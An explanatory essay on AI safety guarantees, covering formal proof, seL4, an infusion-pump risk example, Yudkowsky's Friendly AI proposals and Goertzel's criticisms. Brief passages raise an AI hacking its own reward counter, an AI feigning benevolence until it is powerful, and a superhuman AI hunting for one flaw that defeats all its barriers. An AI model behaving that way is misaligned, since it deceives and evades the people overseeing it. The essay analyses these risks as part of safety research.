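# From absolute proof to quantitative harm bounds: what a "guarantee" of AI safety has meant

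## What a safety guarantee is made of

A safety guarantee for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a claim that the system will be safe, together with the argument, assumptions and degree of certainty behind that claim. The meaning of the phrase has changed. Between about 2000 and 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at his institute wrote about "Friendly AI", an advanced AI whose goals are and remain beneficial to humans. They hoped to prove mathematically that such a system would stay safe, but conceded that the proof could fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also accepts a computed upper limit on the probability of harm, which holds relative to a stated mathematical model of the world. This is a weaker claim than a proof of safety, but people can compute such a limit in some cases. Readers need some logic and probability to judge whether that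 trade is an advance.

### Formal proof

Thomas Hales's *Formal Proof* (2008) defines a formal proof as one in which every logical inference has been checked all the way back to the axioms, the statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Each inference follows a fixed rule, such as the rule that "q" follows from "p" and "if p then q". For example, if 1 is defined as the successor of 0 and 2 as the successor of 1, applying the definition of addition twice proves that 1 + 1 = 2.

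In ordinary proofs, mathematicians skip most of these steps and trust the reader to fill them in, which sometimes goes wrong. Hales points out that Euclid's first proposition assumes that two circles must cross if each passes through the other's centre, which does not follow from Euclid's axioms.

A formal language allows only a fixed set of steps, which makes checking a proof purely mechanical (Harrison 2008). A computer can therefore do the checking, even for a proof that took years to find. Programs that do this are called proof assistants. One of them, HOL Light, has three axioms and ten inference rules, enforced by fewer than 500 lines of code. That code checks every theorem in the system, however long its proof is and whether a person or a program found it.

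Hales had a stake in formal proof, since he was then formalizing his own disputed proof of a famous conjecture, but he gives figures. About three to five bugs had been found in each of the best proof assistants over 15 to 20 years of use, and he knew of only one proof, from 1995, that had been withdrawn because of a bug in such a program. He still declines to call the result "philosophical certainty", since a computer is a physical object and can break.

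The more serious limit is that a proof checker manipulates symbols, so its conclusions are only about what those symbols define. In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala describes the method as representing computer systems as mathematical objects and then proving theorems that "we hope match our ideas of correctness", but the proof does not establish that match.

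The small operating-system core seL4 has one of the most thorough machine-checked proofs of any working software. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by its developers, lists what the proof takes for granted, including that the hardware matches its formal description and that some 340 lines of low-level code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct. "Mathematical proof is proof as long as it talks about formal concepts," the developers write. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees how the system will behave.

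### What is claimed, about what, and how surely

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick, who works on seL4, advises people who meet the word "verified" to find out what exactly the proof establishes, under what conditions it holds, and what it implies in practice. Much the same division works for any safety guarantee. The first part is a specification, a formal statement of what counts as acceptable. The second is what the specification is about, the system together with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings). The third is the degree of certainty with which somebody has connected the two. Dalrymple and colleagues call the procedure that makes this connection the verifier.

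Suppose a hospital lets an AI set the doses on its infusion pumps, the bedside machines that push a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. The drug is an opioid painkiller, and harm means a dangerous overdose. Infusion pumps can harm patients even without AI. *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks*, an announcement from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cites 87 recalls of the pumps between 2005 and 2009, and more than 56,000 reports over five years of adverse events associated with them, including more than 500 deaths. A small fault can be enough to cause an overdose. The FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* describes a keypad that registers one keystroke as several, so that a rate of 10 millilitres an hour becomes 100.

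Engineers have been writing specifications for such pumps for years. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) includes a requirement that a pump deliver nothing in either of its first two operating modes. Written formally, this is "mode = 0 implies flow rate = 0", and the same for mode 1. The paper also reports that an automatic check found a subtle error in one of the pump's requirements, so specification writers make mistakes too. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), the property is that the pump gives no dose immediately after an alarm.

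These requirements relate a pump's inputs to its outputs and leave out the patient, so a pump can satisfy them all while the patient stops breathing. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that without a world model one can verify only relations between input and output, but people care about the outcome. Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2014) included the patient when they analyzed a real clinical problem in *Model-driven safety analysis of closed-loop medical systems*. They simulated a detailed model that included the patient's bodily response, checked a simpler model exhaustively, and showed that the simplification kept the analysis on the cautious side.

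A toy version of the patient will do here. Let C be the concentration of the drug in the blood, u the rate at which the pump delivers it, V the volume of fluid through which it spreads, and k the fraction of the drug that the body clears each hour. Then

dC/dt = u/V − kC

which means that the pump adds drug and the body removes it. Let L be the concentration above which doctors consider an overdose dangerous. The specification is that C stays at or below L at every moment of the year.

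### Five kinds of certainty about one pump

Guarantees that make the same claim about the same subject can differ greatly in certainty. The table gives the statement the hospital could make about one pump over one year at each level of certainty.

| Kind of certainty | What the hospital could assert |
|---|---|
| Proof | Within the model, a dangerous overdose never happens. |
| Sound bound | Within the model, the probability of a dangerous overdose is at most 1 in a million. |
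| Statistical confidence | With 95% confidence, the probability is at most 1 in a million under the conditions of the test. |
| Estimate | The probability is about 0.4 in a million, and may be higher or lower. |
| Limit | The computed figure will approach the probability within the model if the computation runs for ever. |

The proof relies on a limiter between the AI and the pump, a few lines of code that cut any rate above kVL down to kVL. Then u/V can never exceed kL, so the rate of change of C is at most k(L − C). This is negative whenever C is above L, so the concentration falls. A concentration that starts at or below L therefore never rises above L, whatever rate the AI outputs. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI works, which is a large part of the appeal of such proofs.

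The theorem's conclusion, though, is about C, a variable in the model. A patient whose kidneys are failing may clear the drug half as fast as the model assumes. The theorem would still be true, but if the pump ran at the permitted maximum, that patient's actual concentration would drift up towards 2L.

A sound bound is used when the model includes possible faults. Suppose the engineers add three, with these upper bounds on their probability per pump per year: the limiter breaks (0.3 in a million), a nurse's entry of the drug's strength registers wrongly and nobody notices (0.4 in a million), or the patient's clearance drops below k unobserved (0.2 in a million). If none of these faults occurs, the proof above still applies, so an overdose requires at least one of them. The probability that at least one of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, which here is at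 most 0.9 in a million. Rounding up gives a bound of 1 in a million per pump per year on the probability of an overdose.

The true value within the model may be much lower than the bound, since faults can coincide and some do no damage. The bound is called "sound" because the true value cannot be higher. A bound of 1 would also be sound but useless, and such a bound is usually called "vacuous".

Across a million pumps, a limit of 1 in a million per pump per year means at most one expected overdose a year. That limit is consistent with overdoses happening one at a time, or with a bad software update causing them on every pump in the same hour.

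Statistical confidence comes from observation. Suppose the hospital runs pumps for n pump-years and sees no dangerous overdose. If overdoses occur independently with probability p per pump-year, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p of 1 in a million, this chance drops below 5% only when n reaches about three million, which would take a hospital group with 10,000 pumps 300 years. The "95%" describes the method, meaning that if the true probability were above 1 in a million, a record with no overdoses would occur less than 5% of the time.

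Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the same reasoning with a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human having to step in, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. "Probably" is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure, so the confidence is only 63%. They rightly add that the inference no longer holds when conditions change, for example when human drivers grow more aggressive once they are used to the cars. For the pumps, the change might be a new drug or a ward with sicker patients.

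An estimate is a best figure that may fall above or below the true value. The hospital might simulate ten million pump-years in its model, count four overdoses, and report a risk of 0.4 in a million per pump-year. The same count can support a stronger statement, a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.92 in a million. Many risk figures are reported without such a limit, and for some it could not be calculated because they come from an expert's judgement rather than a count.

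The last kind of guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit. If the simulation keeps running, the tally of overdoses divided by simulated pump-years will converge on the probability within the model. This is a theorem, but it doesn't bound the error at any given time. After 100,000 simulated pump-years, the tally will most likely be zero whether the probability is 1 in a million or 5 in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. A method guaranteed only to cover every case eventually is at level 6 or 7. Level 8 requires a formula for how much remains uncovered at a given time, and sound bounds begin at level 9.

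### The probability of harm if the model is right

Apart from statistical confidence drawn from real pumps, every statement in the table is about the model. Conditional probability is the tool for saying what follows for the ward. The probability of A given B is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with kidney disease, and 9 patients suffer an overdose, 5 of them with kidney disease, then the probability of overdose is 9 in 1,000 overall and 5 in 100 given kidney disease. Both figures are correct, but quoting one as if it were the other is a serious mistake.

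Write H for a dangerous overdose on a given pump this year and M for the event that the model is right, in the sense that the real pump and patient behave as it describes. The sound bound is a statement about P(H | M). The patient's interest is in P(H), and the two are related by

P(H) = P(H | M) × P(M) + P(H | not M) × P(not M)

Suppose the engineers are 99% sure of their model, and that with a wrong model the chance of an overdose would be 1 in 1,000. Then P(H) is about 11 in a million, eleven times the advertised figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, which the calculation left out. If nobody can put a limit on the chance of an overdose when the model is wrong, the lowest upper bound they can justify for P(H) is roughly 1 in 100.

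This problem grows over time. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, a system with a full proof meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. With one step per hour, a year has 8,760 steps, and an ε of 1 in a million allows a failure probability of up to 0.87% over the year. To keep the pump's failure probability within 1 in a million over the year, the engineers would need an ε of about 1 in 9 billion per hour. They would also need grounds for believing that figure, which no calculation inside the model can provide.

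Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this. They propose writing much of the uncertainty into the model, as the engineers did with their three faults, and they argue that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be false. A world model makes those beliefs explicit, so that other people can challenge them. A sceptic can answer that the doubt has only moved from the claim that the system is safe to the assumption that the model is right, where a figure with six zeros makes it easier to overlook. The pump is a favourable case, because doctors can measure k and count overdoses. Checking the model is harder for a system that acts on whole economies or on people who are trying to outwit it. In both cases, the question is what is gained by replacing a strong claim that nobody could establish with a weaker one that can be computed.

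## What "provably Friendly AI" promised, and what its authors conceded

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not present his first long work on Friendly AI, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), as a matter of proof. The Singularity Institute, the small non-profit where he worked, published it and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky announced an early version to a mailing list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), which did not name proof among the work's main topics. Those topics included "ethical injunctions", the psychology of humans and AIs, and "wireheading", in which an AI learns to trigger its own reward signal. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Creating Friendly AI* says the book is about how to build a benevolent goal system, not which goals to put in it.

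*What is Friendly AI?*, a short companion essay, rejects the idea of a hostile machine held back by safeguards, arguing that "if the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." Safety therefore depended on what the AI wanted. This was difficult to secure because Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own code many times, and its goals would have to survive every change.

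### Friendliness as an invariant

By 2005 he had turned this into a mathematical problem. *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2005) defined Friendliness as an invariant (a property that stays the same through every change) that a self-improving AI can be proved to obey. It divided the work into four tasks: describe a class of invariants that such an AI could provably keep, build an AI that proves it keeps a given one, translate a human intention into an invariant, and "intend something good".

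Yudkowsky pointed out in the same message that a proof can establish that the AI keeps its invariant, but not that the invariant is the right one. His example was AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that maximizes a reward signal. If somebody proved that a self-improving version of AIXI would always "maximize reward channel", the AI might redefine the channel as a counter inside itself and increase it forever. Its behaviour would still obey the theorem, "but you would have proved something unhelpful".

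The message also includes probabilities, which is surprising given the later reputation of these ideas. Yudkowsky wanted to include the chance of a transistor error in the calculation, and he cited a design for a molecular computer part with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴ as a model of how to do it. For the match between what the programmers intended and what they had written down, he hoped the AI could reach "say, 90% probability", but he had no method for this and said he was still trying to figure it out. If the chips are nearly perfect and the goal is right with probability 90%, the whole system is right with probability of about 90%, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the choice of goal, which the proof does not cover.

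### Who said "provably Friendly"

In October 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, published *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because readers often took them as a promise of certainty. People often accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AI, but Muehlhauser could not find an example of Yudkowsky using the phrase.

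A year later, after a tip from a reader, the institute added some near matches to the MIRI post. In October 2008 Yudkowsky wrote "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it, and mentioned in a blog comment a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". That December he wrote that "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" were the only way he could see to aim narrowly enough to create a Friendly AI.

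The phrase is more common among critics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), in a summary of the institute's views that he stressed did not quote anyone in particular. Muehlhauser was right that the phrase misrepresented Yudkowsky, but "provably" was Yudkowsky's own word, and he had seldom explained it. Two of the three passages from 2008 are about changes an AI makes to its own code, which is where his argument for proof starts.

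### Errors that add up

Suppose an AI makes n changes to itself, and each has a probability ε of corrupting its goals, independently of the others. As with the pump's hourly steps, the chance that all n go well is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

which is close to e^(−nε) when ε is small. For an ε of 1 in 10,000, which would be an excellent record for a human programmer, the chances are as follows.

| Changes made | Chance that none has corrupted the goals |
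|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | about 0.005% (5 in 100,000) |

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) describes an AI making a million code changes in a row, none of which may be catastrophic. For a 99% chance of no error across all of them, the chance of error per change, ε, would have to be about 1 in 100 million. Testing could not establish a rate that low in practice, because 95% confidence would require about 300 million trials without an error.

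Proof offers a way out because its steps do not fail independently. Yudkowsky explained what he meant by "provable" in a September 2005 mailing-list message, which the MIRI post quotes at length. He wrote that the important property of a proof is that, if its axioms are consistent, ten thousand steps are as reliable as ten, because "there are no independent sources of failure." He did not claim that a proof is certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent.

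This is true of machine-checked proofs. But a human referee who lets a mistake through at one step in 1,000 has about 5 chances in 100,000 of checking 10,000 steps without letting one through, which is as bad as the last row of the table.

An AI could use such proofs to protect its goals as it modifies itself. A version of the AI is "sound" if it has the intended goals and replaces itself only with a version that it has proved to be sound. If the first version is sound, so is every later version, because each one was proved sound by the version before it. Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee of about this strength. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from December 2008, he asked for techniques that would survive a billion successive self-modifications.

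He expected the proofs to be hard to find. He compared them to proofs about computer chips, where no known algorithm could prove a whole design correct within the age of the universe, but engineers can supply intermediate steps for a machine to verify. An AI that reasoned at least as well as a human mathematician might supply those steps itself. He admitted that this was as hard as building an AI, but said that building one was already the goal.

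The chain also depends on assumptions that it cannot prove. In January 2005 Yudkowsky had given the example of a proof that the AI is stable if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that those axioms cannot prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent. Few mathematicians worry about this, and the doubt is tiny compared with the others.

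### The error that every version shares

The compounding argument concerns new errors, which enter one change at a time. An error that is there at the start, such as a badly chosen goal, is a different matter. Let q be the probability of such an error, and δ the small chance of a fresh one that remains at each change even with proofs. Then the probability that all is well after n changes is

(1 − q)(1 − δ)ⁿ

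Proof makes δ tiny but doesn't change q. If q is 10%, δ is 1 in a trillion and there are a million changes, the result is 0.9 × 0.999999, or about 90%. Without proofs, at the error rate from the table, it would be practically zero. But further proofs can't raise the result above 90%.

An AI proven to keep its goals through every change would also keep a mistaken goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues recognized a version of this problem, writing that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They did not want to let an AI's values drift, because random changes would probably be worse. They suggested giving the AI a more abstract fixed goal, such as doing what people would have asked for if they knew everything the AI knows.

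This moves the difficulty into the specification. "Keep the drug concentration below L" is easy to write as a formula, but what people would want if they knew more is hard to write that way. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005), an AI researcher who had criticized the institute's earlier guidelines, credited it with some progress. He noted that the guidelines had relied on words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, and that Yudkowsky's newer proposal no longer did. But he thought the proposal failed to answer his other criticisms and brought new problems.

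### What the institute conceded

The institute claimed that it might be able to prove what an AI was trying to do given its knowledge, but not what the AI would do to the world. "We can't make guarantees about the final outcome", Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote. Their example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, but they might be able to tell that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought strong guarantees about motivation were possible because code runs on a chip, where almost nothing happens by chance. An AI that fails with one tactic can try another, but one that has damaged its own goals may not want to repair them.

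*What I Think, If Not Why* also limits the guarantee to the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, rather than the external consequences. This is narrower than the infusion pump theorem, which was about the drug in a modelled patient's blood. The equivalent theorem for the pump would be that its controller always tries to keep the patient safe, which is worth having but is compatible with an overdose. The Friendly AI proof is also less demanding, because no one has to write down a model of the world in advance.

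In the MIRI post, Muehlhauser conceded that nobody can be 100% certain that a formal specification of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the formal reasoning contains no errors. He gave the example of "provably secure" encryption schemes that attackers later broke. He thought friendliness much harder to specify than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy". He concluded that, all else equal, proofs give people more confidence than they could otherwise have.

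He did not say how much more. A draft chapter by Yudkowsky (2006), published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, helps explain why. Physicists worried about a laboratory disaster can use a precise, well-confirmed model to calculate that its probability is below some minute figure. Yudkowsky wrote that no such calculation was available for AI. But the chapter also explains well why limits are useful. Civil engineers need not know the exact load that will break a bridge; they can choose a design they understand and show that it carries at least 30 tons. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to work like this, but he proposed no way to quantify the remaining doubt.

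### "It definitely won't work"

The MIRI post sums up the institute's message on Friendly AI with the slogan that a design proved correct might work, but "if we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work". The first half follows from the concessions. The compounding argument does not support the second half, which claims certainty even though the post explains why certainty is out of reach.

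The argument fails if the error rate falls fast enough as the changes accumulate. Suppose the rate is 1 in 10,000 for the first thousand changes and halves with each further thousand, because the AI is becoming a better programmer. The expected number of errors is then 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2, and the chance of making no errors never falls below about 82%.

Yudkowsky himself forecast that the errors would stop. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a default outcome in which an AI first improves itself haphazardly, with some drift in its values, and then becomes clever enough for guaranteed self-improvement, at which point its values freeze. If that forecast is right, the n in the formula counts only the changes before the freeze. An AI that made 1,000 such changes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of altering its goals, would have about a 90% chance of keeping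 them. Yudkowsky would have said that 1 in 10,000 is far too low an error rate for builders with "shallow insights", and he may have been right, but neither he nor his critics had measured the rate.

A footnote in the MIRI post qualifies the slogan further. Muehlhauser did not expect an entire AI to be formally verified, or think this necessary. He suggested that only the top, controlling layer might be provable. Most of the system would then be unproved, though by the institute's own account it might still work.

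Yudkowsky also had an argument that did not depend on counting changes. The LessWrong post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* warned that the institute's friendliness proof might be wrong, and favored partial safety measures that people were more likely to achieve. In the comments, Yudkowsky denied that he was seeking perfect safety. He objected that people who are content with an approach that seems to have a 40% chance never examine it closely enough to find out that the real chance is about zero. He argued that people find the flaws by trying to solve a subproblem so well that they know it is solved.

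This is a better argument than the slogan, and anyone who has tried to write out a proof will recognize it. But it supports attempting proofs, and much of the benefit would come even if nobody finished one. It also depends on Yudkowsky's judgement that the rival ideas he had seen were hopeless, which outsiders could not check.

### Goertzel and other critics

Goertzel had a stake in the dispute because he was building OpenCog, a general-purpose AI that the institute had helped to fund. He had also once been the institute's nominal director of research. By his account, some of the institute's sympathizers now told him that going ahead without a proof was "essentially equivalent to killing all people".

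Goertzel began with the word "provably." A proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, he wrote, so "provably" safe could at most mean that safety follows from mathematics plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He asked whether that party would be the great majority of scientists or the institute. Nobody at the institute seems to have settled this, and a proof can't settle it, since people can agree on every step and still disagree about the assumptions.

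He also objected that scientists might revise the laws of physics on which a proof relies, and the proof might then no longer hold. This matters less for a guarantee about the AI's code, because engineers learn how often chips fail by testing them, and a new theory of gravity would not change the test results. It is a serious objection to any guarantee about what a superhuman AI does outside the chip, but the institute had already disclaimed such guarantees.

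Goertzel doubted that anyone could build such an AI, arguing that high intelligence on a realistic amount of computing power requires some fundamental unpredictability. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had published, but it needed far too much computation to be practical. The institute's best examples were no more practical. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed to Gödel machines, theoretical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, but called them "toy systems".

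Yudkowsky answered the general form of this objection. No method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, he argued, but engineers still build chips that multiply correctly because they choose designs they can understand. He also argued that a machine's goal can be predictable even when its moves are not, as Deep Blue showed. Both replies assume that the goal is written where a person can read it, as Deep Blue's was by its programmers. Goertzel doubted that human values could be put into an AI that way, since people mostly understand them through experience and empathy. He expected an AI to learn them by dealing with people, which he admitted "is not the sort of process that readily lends itself to guarantees".

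He proposed an experimental approach instead, in which researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and decide on the next step once they had a theory that fitted the evidence. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, kept to this middle course. They thought a guarantee was unlikely to be possible by any method, but saw other options besides holding back AI development or plunging in recklessly.

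The institute replied that experiments on weak systems might reveal little about strong ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough not to need to. Whether this objection defeats Goertzel's plan depends mostly on how fast AI improves. If an AI can go from modest to overwhelming ability in weeks, experiments with toddler-like and butler-like AIs would come too late to teach researchers much. Goertzel expected a gradual path, with an AI plainly at the level of a very intelligent human before any sudden jump, which would give researchers time to notice and correct a deception. The case for insisting on proof of safety depended on the speed of progress, and neither side could prove its view of that speed.

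Others worried that if careful researchers stopped to work on safety, careless ones would finish first. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky answered that people who say this can vividly imagine a rival beating them, but not their own mistake killing everyone. He may be right about how they think, but that doesn't reduce the risk of a careless rival finishing first.

Some commenters on LessWrong wanted several imperfect barriers instead of one proof. If three barriers each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Others replied that a superhuman AI would look for a single flaw that defeats all three, which would raise the chance of failure back to one in ten. The case for proof also relied on multiplying independent probabilities: when failures are independent, a long series of changes is likely to include at least one, but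 several barriers are unlikely to all fail at once. Both sides had to assume something about whether failures are linked, and neither had data.

Some people already doubted the proof itself in 2004. A member of the mailing list where Yudkowsky posted had trouble seeing how anyone could make a provably safe implementation, and Metaqualia (2004), another member, agreed that one probably cannot prove beyond doubt that a solution is good. Later a LessWrong commenter feared that researchers would prove a design safe and then discover that the proof or its definition of "safety" was wrong. Cryptographers were still making both mistakes after decades of practice, he wrote, and the builders of an advanced AI would not have decades to refine their methods.

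## How a system with a correct proof can still fail

Cryptography has documented cases of both mistakes. The oldest in MIRI's post on proofs is an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt its messages could also factor n, a large product of two secret primes. Mathematicians believe that factoring n is impractical when n is large enough, but nobody has proved it, so the scheme's security was conditional on that assumption.

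In Rabin's scheme, a sender turns a message m into the remainder of m² after division by n, and decrypting means finding a square root. There are usually four. For example, when n is 77, or 7 × 11, the squares of 10, 32, 45 and 67 all leave a remainder of 23. Anyone who knows both 10 and 45 can factor 77, because their difference, 35, shares the factor 7 with 77. Rabin's proof uses this fact. Someone who can find these square roots could square a number of their own, find a root of the remainder, and about half the time get one that reveals the factors of n.

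Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could trick the owner of the secret primes into helping. The attacker squares 10, divides by 77, and sends the remainder, 23, to the owner as if it were an encrypted message. If the owner decrypts it and reveals the answer as 32 or 45, the attacker can factor 77 and read every message. Rabin's theorem is still true, but his definition of security left out attackers who can ask for decryptions. The attack follows the steps of his proof, with the owner finding the square roots. Even partial answers can be enough. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of the RSA encryption system using the error messages returned after failed attempts.

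A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the specification, where Rabin's scheme went wrong. It also includes the model of the environment, the program that checks the proof, and the code and hardware that the proof leaves out.

### Attacks that the model leaves out

seL4's developers say their current proof does not cover the hardware, the hand-written low-level code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, or devices that can write to memory without going through the processor. A separate proof shows that secrets do not leak from one program to another, but it assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can escape. "We know this not to be the case," the developers write. The proof covers what programs can read from the kernel's storage, but not what they can learn from timing.

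Timing matters because programs share a processor's caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. One program can detect another's changes to the cache by timing its own reads. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, give an example based on Spectre, an attack made public in January 2018. A piece of code reads item i of a list only if i is less than the list's length. Someone could prove, in a reasonable model, that this code never brings anything from outside the list into the cache. But many modern processors guess the result of the length check and start reading before finishing the check. When the guess is wrong, they discard the value but leave a trace in the cache.

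Their other example is "row-hammer", in which an attacker corrupts memory cells without writing to them. In the model behind a typical proof, a cell changes only when something writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot point out that neither attack refutes any theorem. People can therefore easily keep quoting the theorem after it has stopped being useful.

Repairing such an assumption takes a long time. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that his group is still trying to prove that seL4 closes these timing channels, eight years after Spectre. The proof needs hardware that can clear its internal state between programs. Earlier researchers had found that x86 and Arm processors lacked instructions for clearing much of this state, which made some channels impossible to close. A research processor that the group helped to develop now has the instructions. Sison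 also describes a gap where programs call the kernel. The seL4 manual explains in English what happens during these calls, but nobody has yet proved that the kernel's formal specification matches those descriptions.

Few users could find such gaps for themselves. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside phrases like "unhackable" or "bug free", although its developers explicitly disclaim such descriptions.

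On the other hand, the list of assumptions is short enough to read. Gerwin Klein of the seL4 project explained that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", so people looking for weaknesses can concentrate on what remains. An ordinary operating system has no such list, so any part of it could contain a weakness.

### Wrong proofs

In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published OMS, a digital signature scheme, with a proof that it was secure. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. According to MIRI, the four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed. A proof assistant should catch this kind of mistake.

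Nobody knows how common such errors are, and little has been measured. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that calls its own evidence anecdotal, quotes two mathematicians with very different estimates. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of reviews, said that most of the new results were true but that the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". The other mathematician put the share of badly flawed papers at about 1%. The two may have had different kinds of flaw in mind.

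The essay also claims that wrong proofs usually have true conclusions. When David Hilbert's publishers prepared his collected papers, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting them, and she repaired all but one without major changes to the theorems. If that pattern held for safety proofs, an error in the proof would often be harmless.

When a proof is flawed, the theorem may be less likely to be true in security than in mathematics. Mathematicians choose which theorems to pursue, and they seem to have a good sense of what is likely to be true. A security claim has to hold against people looking for a single exception, and the system's designer has reasons outside mathematics for wanting it to be true. The OMS theorem, for example, had a flawed proof and was also false.

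### The code around the proof

The best measurements come from searches for bugs in proved software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. The protocols for doing this are notoriously hard to program correctly.

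Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and used a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. They spent more than eight months searching for protocol bugs in particular. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
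| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer (unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk) | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. In one, code that a tool had generated from a proved function ran out of memory when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover the function's memory use. The parts of the trusted base that contained the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, which makes it easier to decide what to test.

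The zero in the last row is the strongest evidence for proof, because it means that Fonseca and colleagues searched for eight months without finding an error of the kind the proofs were meant to exclude. They also sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four widely used distributed systems without such proofs. Twelve were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing totals, because the unproved systems were much larger and had many more users. They also did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so the 16 bugs they found in the proved systems are a minimum.

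One explanation for why proof still helps is that it adds redundancy. A programmer's mistake is enough to make an ordinary program fail, but a proved component fails, in the respects the proof covers, only if a gap in the specification or checker also happens to hide the mistake.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar result from random testing. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, so a faulty compiler can break a correct program. The researchers' tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that each had only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it usually had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers,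 and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning at least once.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. The first six bugs found that made it produce wrong code were in the front end, which the proof did not then cover. Two others came from its model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

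By early 2011 researchers had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with programs generated by Csmith, and could find no wrong-code errors in the version then under development. It had none of the errors they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, where most of the optimization happens. Csmith did not generate programs with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so this result covers only part of the language. A reply to Regehr, in *Trust, But Verify*, describes later cases in which Csmith's programs made CompCert stop with an internal error, after its developers had added a new type of integer. In these cases CompCert did not produce a wrong program.

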